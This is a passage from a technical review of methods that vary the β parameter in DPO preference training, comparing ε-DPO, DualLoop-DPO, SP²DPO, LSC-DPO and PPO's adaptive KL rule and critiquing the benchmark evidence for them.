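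The range of β may also have put TR-DPO at a disadvantage. If a run had five full phases and each reached its optimum, TR-DPO's β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 would correspond to DPO at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.002. Most of the TR-DPO models would then lie in the high-KL part of the chart, where quality may already be falling. Runs at β = 1 or 2 would have improved the comparison at low KL. Repeated seeds would also help, because each curve has only four points.

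Comparing the methods at equal KL doesn't settle which one to use, either. As Gorbatovski and colleagues say, drift isn't bad if the answers improve. Someone who can measure quality reliably may care more about the highest quality each method reaches than about the KL at which it gets there. ε-DPO also reached a higher peak than DPO in Lee and colleagues' chart, but the size of its lead is unknown.

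### UltraFeedback scores and the path of β

The benchmark results for larger models don't control for KL. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, which PairRM had ranked. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
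|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, periodic | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO has the best length-corrected score and the best Arena-Hard score, but both forms of TR-DPO have higher raw win rates. With Mistral 7B Instruct, ε-DPO raised the length-corrected score from DPO's 26.8% to 35.6%, while its Arena-Hard score of 17.2% was below SimPO's 21.0%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPO and ε-DPO both got 8.0 with Llama.

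The other methods' scores come from earlier papers rather than new runs. For ε-DPO, Lee and colleagues searched four learning rates and three values of ε, with the initial β fixed at 0.01, the best value for DPO in the SimPO experiments. Picking the best of these twelve settings could account for a point or so of the lead over SimPO, but probably not for the six-point lead over DPO.

It is harder to say whether a lower fixed β could account for the improvement, because the paper plots the shares of pairs for which β went down and up, at intervals of a fifth of an epoch, rather than β itself. With a larger ε, both shares were larger, and forward KL and the length-corrected win rate rose faster. This would be consistent with β falling during training and the added drift producing at least part of the improvement.

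β starts at 0.01 and, with ε = 0.01 and about 470 steps, could in principle end anywhere between 0.0001 and 1.1. If the rule lowered β for 70% of pairs and raised it for 30% throughout, β would end at 0.0016. DPO runs with β fixed at a few values between 0.001 and 0.01, or declining on a preset schedule, would show whether the test on each pair helps.

The increase in both shares is a little odd. For a fixed policy, a larger ε should make a steady rise or fall slightly less common, since the log-ratio has to keep moving in one direction over a wider range. Larger policy changes in those runs might explain the increase. Rounding might also explain it if the code mixes the logits at 16-bit precision, because a 1% adjustment can be smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

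The third-party summary of *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* also lists an ablation that separates the two jobs of ε, with Anthropic-HH and an initial β of 0.05. One setting determines how far apart the values of β in the test are, and the other how far β moves afterwards. The win rates were:

| How far β moves | Test distance 0.5% | Test distance 1% | Test distance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 74.9% |
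| 1% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| 2% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 74.6% |

With the test distance fixed, changing how far β moves altered the win rate by at most 1.8 points. We would expect a larger effect if a well-chosen path for β were the main source of the improvement. Changing the test distance altered the win rate by up to 5 points, even though in theory it should change the decision only for pairs that are nearly tied.

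## β set from measured KL or from the content of a pair

β-DPO and ε-DPO both adjust β from the log-probabilities of recorded responses, so neither responds to drift itself. Two proposals from 2026 use other information. DualLoop-DPO measures KL during training and moves β according to whether KL is above or below a target. SP²DPO has language models rate every preference pair before training, and the ratings set a β for each pair. Reinforcement learning has long had a simple rule for holding KL near a target, and it is a useful standard for both.

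### The older rule

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, describes a version with a KL penalty whose coefficient, β, can change after each policy update. β doubles if the KL between the old and new policies is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. The starting value hardly matters because the rule corrects it quickly.

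Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language models and measured KL from the original model instead of the previous update. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a KL target and let β vary:

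e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats. If the measured KL is 10, the relative error is 0.25, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates. Their runs on such tasks had about 1,950 updates, so β had plenty of time to reach the right level.

The rule works because PPO explicitly penalizes drift on the responses it samples. The same samples provide the KL estimate, and a larger β strengthens the penalty from the next update on. If the policy has already drifted too far, the penalty moves it back toward the reference model.

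Even then, the rule can react badly to a large error. In a PPO run with an adaptive β in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having drifted so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses a controller that also accounts for the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Its KL target is 0.15 nats per token, with an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20, and its settings are meant to bring KL up to the target in under 200 steps.

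### Why the same move may have a different effect in DPO

As in the SGD sweep, raising β makes the update on a pair larger while β · Δ is below about 1.28 and smaller above that. It does not strengthen a KL penalty, because the DPO loss has no KL term.

Suppose KL is above target and the rule raises β from 0.1 to 0.102. With PPO, the pull towards the reference gets 2% stronger. With DPO, the update on a pair with a margin of 5 nats also gets 1.4% stronger, while the update on a pair with a margin of 30 nats gets 3.7% weaker. If most margins are still small, the rule speeds up the policy's drift from the reference when it should slow it down. Adam would cancel much of a slow change in overall step size, so the main effect would be on the relative weights of the pairs.

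Also, nothing usually pulls the policy back, because an update on a single pair always widens that pair's margin, whatever β is. Conflicting labels can pull it back. If 75% of the labels on a pair prefer the same response, doubling β from 0.1 would halve the optimal margin from 11 nats to 5.5, so a policy already at 11 nats would move back. When each pair has only one label, this can happen only through similar pairs whose labels disagree.

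Measuring KL also takes extra work, because a DPO run would have to generate responses just for this purpose. HyPO, a variant of DPO, adds an explicit KL penalty whose coefficient is separate from β. Applying the older rule to that coefficient could avoid the problem of direction.

### DualLoop-DPO

Chai instead applies the feedback to DPO's own β. The method has a fast loop, which changes β from batch to batch, and a slow loop, which changes a base value over the course of the run:

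Fast loop: β_total = β_base · (1 + λ · H)

Slow loop: β_base ← β_base · exp[η · (KL_avg − KL_target) / KL_target]

H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and λ is 4. KL_avg is a running average of the measured KL, the target is 0.04, and η is 0.01. β_base starts at 0.1, is kept between 0.05 and 2, and does not change while KL_avg is within 10% of the target.

The fast loop raises β when the model is uncertain. This strengthens the update when the margin is near zero, as Chai intends. Chai also says raising β enforces larger margins, but this is true only early on, because a larger β makes the updates fade at a smaller margin.

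The slow loop raises β when KL is above target and lowers it when KL is below, as in reinforcement learning. But Chai also says that low values of β give weak gradients and high values cause excessive drift. If that were right, the slow loop would increase drift whenever it was already too high, so the rule makes sense only if a larger β restrains drift.

In a run of 120 steps, the slow loop has limited room to act. If KL stayed at one level throughout, β_base would end at these values:

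| KL relative to target | β_base after 120 steps |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.05 (the minimum, reached at step 70) |
| Half the target | 0.055 |
| At the target | 0.10 |
| Twice the target | 0.33 |

The fast loop is probably more important. Chai doesn't define H exactly, but if it is scaled from 0 to 1, the fast loop can multiply β_base by up to five. If H is the entropy of the model's preference between the two responses, it starts at its maximum because every margin is initially zero, and training would begin at β = 0.5.

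### Large win rates from a very small experiment

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs from UltraFeedback for 120 steps, with four pairs per step and one random seed. The runs used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the answers, on 50 to 200 prompts per comparison.

On 200 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, DualLoop-DPO won 87.0% of comparisons with the untrained base model, 86.3% with fixed-β DPO and 86.0% with DPO on a preset schedule for β. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points, but they treat two judgments of the same prompt as independent. They also leave out variation between training runs because the experiment used only one seed.

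These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's sweep over fixed values. There, DPO with β = 0.2 beat the base model in 92% of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini, or 88% on average. DualLoop-DPO did no better against the base model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods should therefore be about even, yet DualLoop-DPO won 86% of their direct comparisons. The sweep used only 50 prompts, so the 88% is imprecise. But even if the true figure were 79%, about two standard errors lower, DualLoop-DPO should win only around 64% of comparisons against fixed β. Real preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a discrepancy this large needs an explanation, and Chai doesn't give one.

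The two judges also disagreed about how DualLoop-DPO compares with other dynamic methods. It beat both β-DPO and ε-DPO in 91% of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini, but in 64% according to Gemini. Overall, the judges agreed 76.8% of the time. Cohen's κ, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was about 0.38. It is low because two judges who both usually favour the same method would agree about 63% of the time by chance.

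On other kinds of prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat fixed β in 86.0% of comparisons on helpfulness, 75.0% on resistance to flattery and 83.3% on safety. But it won only 30.5% of safety comparisons with the base model. According to the judges, all the DPO variants made the model less safe, and DualLoop-DPO reduced safety the least.

The fixed-β baseline may also have been too weak. Chai tried only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the largest did best. If the fast loop did keep β between 0.25 and 0.5 for much of the run, a fixed β in that range might have done just as well.

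In the ablations, removing the running average of KL reduced the win rate from 86% to 78%, and removing either the fast loop or the limits on β_base reduced it to 80%. The first result is surprising because the slow loop changes β_base by only about 1% per step, which already smooths out measurement noise. If the effect of removing the limits is real, β_base reached one of them. The lower limit is far more likely, since reaching the upper limit of 2 would require KL to average 3.5 times the target. Reaching the lower limit would mean that KL was below target for most of the run.

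Chai doesn't report the KL that DualLoop-DPO or any baseline reached, so the paper doesn't show whether the method holds KL at its target of 0.04. It also doesn't specify whether that target is per token or per response. For a 500-token answer, 0.04 nats per token is 20 nats per response, so the target is fairly loose if it is per token and very tight if it is per response. Nobody appears to have shown that any other published scheme can hold KL at a stated target in DPO by changing β.

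### SP²DPO: ratings in place of feedback

SP²DPO takes no measurements during training. He and colleagues argue that a pair in which one response is dangerous or false should influence the model more than a pair that differs only in style. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and both responses and gives three ratings:

- The category of the main difference: safety, factuality, instruction following, reasoning, helpfulness or style. If several apply, the one earliest in this list counts.
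- The magnitude of the difference, from 0 to 1.
- Its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the difference is real and the preference objectively justified.

The product of magnitude and confidence sets β:

β = 0.03 + 0.27 · magnitude · confidence

The category helps people audit the ratings but doesn't enter the formula. A clear factual error with magnitude 0.8 and confidence 0.9 gets β = 0.22, and a doubtful stylistic difference with magnitude 0.3 and confidence 0.5 gets β = 0.07.

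By default, three models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) rate each pair under three versions of the instructions. The method takes the median product for each model, converts it to β and averages the three results. If the medians are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the three β values are 0.192, 0.165 and 0.057, and the pair's β is 0.138. The 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs in the study require about 540,000 ratings, which can be reused to train any number of models. One weakness is that the instructions tell the rater which response is labeled as preferred, which could make it less likely to detect a wrong label.

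He and colleagues prove that a β for each pair is not equivalent to a fixed weight on each pair's loss. The two match only at the start of training. Later, the updates on high-β pairs fade sooner, which can reverse the priorities that the ratings are supposed to set:

| Margin, nats | Gradient weight at β = 0.03 | Gradient weight at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
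| 20 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

Above a margin of about 10 nats, the lowest-rated pair influences the model more than the highest-rated pair. If 75% of labellers agreed on each pair, the optimal margin would be 37 nats for the lowest-rated pair and 3.7 nats for the highest-rated pair. Whether SP²DPO puts more emphasis on important pairs therefore depends on the size of the margins, which He and colleagues don't include in their main results.

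### SP²DPO scores about the same as a tuned fixed β

He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2. The fixed-β baseline is the best of β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for each model. As a control, they gave each pair a random β between 0.03 and 0.3. The table shows length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
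|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random β for each pair | 6.02 | 39.35 | – | 32.02 |
| Best fixed β | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
| SP²DPO, default ratings | 6.82 | 41.02 | – | 34.19 |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

With the default ratings, SP²DPO scored slightly below the best fixed β on all three models for which the paper gives both results. The claimed improvement on two of the four models relies on the best version of the method for each one. He and colleagues had nine single-rater versions to choose from, compared with three fixed values of β, and chose among them by the same benchmark score they report. The gains were 0.10 and 1.07 points, well within the noise for a benchmark of about 800 prompts. Choosing the rater and instructions separately for each model is also a form of tuning, which SP²DPO was supposed to avoid.

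The ratings seem to contain some useful information. The default version beat random β by 0.8 points on Qwen3, 1.7 on Gemma and 2.2 on Llama. However, the random values probably had a different average and spread from the rated ones. A better control would shuffle the rated values among the pairs, changing only which β each pair gets. A second control would use the ratings as fixed weights on the loss instead of using them to set β, since He and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods important.

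The sweep for the fixed-β baseline started at 0.1, but SP²DPO can use values down to 0.03, and Liu and colleagues found the best β to be 0.01 or 0.02 for three chat models. The main evaluation doesn't include KL, so we can't tell whether SP²DPO drifted more or less than DPO with a fixed β.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) vary β by prompt without asking a language model for ratings. They train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compare each model's implicit reward gaps on the remaining prompts with how strongly human annotators preferred one response. A small network then learns a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt, and the main training run divides β by it. An 8B Llama model trained this way reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4% for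 DPO. That version also normalized for length and required larger reward gaps for stronger preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying β.

### Other teams' tests against a fixed β

The most informative outside test of dynamic β comes from Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with fixed β, β-DPO, ε-DPO and their own method, LSC-DPO, from five starting values of β. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

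| Starting β | Fixed β | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

When each method starts from its best β, ε-DPO does about as well as fixed β, and β-DPO does worse. ε-DPO has a clear advantage only when β starts too high, at 0.05 or 0.1, as one would expect if its main effect is to lower β during training. On Qwen3 8B, ε-DPO scored 19.4%, fixed β 17.2% and β-DPO 16.4%, so ε-DPO may have some benefit beyond correcting a poor starting value. But the best fixed β was again the lowest tested, 0.01, and a lower one might have done better.

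LSC-DPO did best throughout, but here Qu and colleagues are testing their own method. It keeps β times the average margin near a target z, usually 0.4:

β ← β · exp[−η · (β · mean Δ − z)]

β falls as the margins grow, and would settle at 0.01 for an average margin of 40 nats and 0.004 for 100 nats. This stops the updates from fading, which removes the main way β limits drift under Adam. DualLoop-DPO does the opposite, raising β once the policy has drifted past its target. Both papers report large gains over fixed β, so win rates are weak evidence of whether a method controls drift.

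Qu and colleagues also tested preset schedules for β on Llama. These scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, close to the 19.2% for fixed β, so changing β over time doesn't by itself explain LSC-DPO's result.

None of these studies appears to compare a dynamic β with a fixed β after a joint search over β and the learning rate. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* doesn't test any dynamic method, but it shows why such a search matters. In its grid of fixed settings for Qwen3 4B, the best combination of β and learning rate scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means it would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. That is nearly the margin by which DualLoop-DPO beat its fixed-β baseline. DPO itself improved the model by less, 176 points, and the worst settings left it below its starting point.

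The paper also finds that the best settings change with model size and training data, so a baseline that uses a learning rate from another study may be far from its best. But a proper search need not take much compute, because the ranking of settings after 20–30% of training was already a useful guide to the final ranking.
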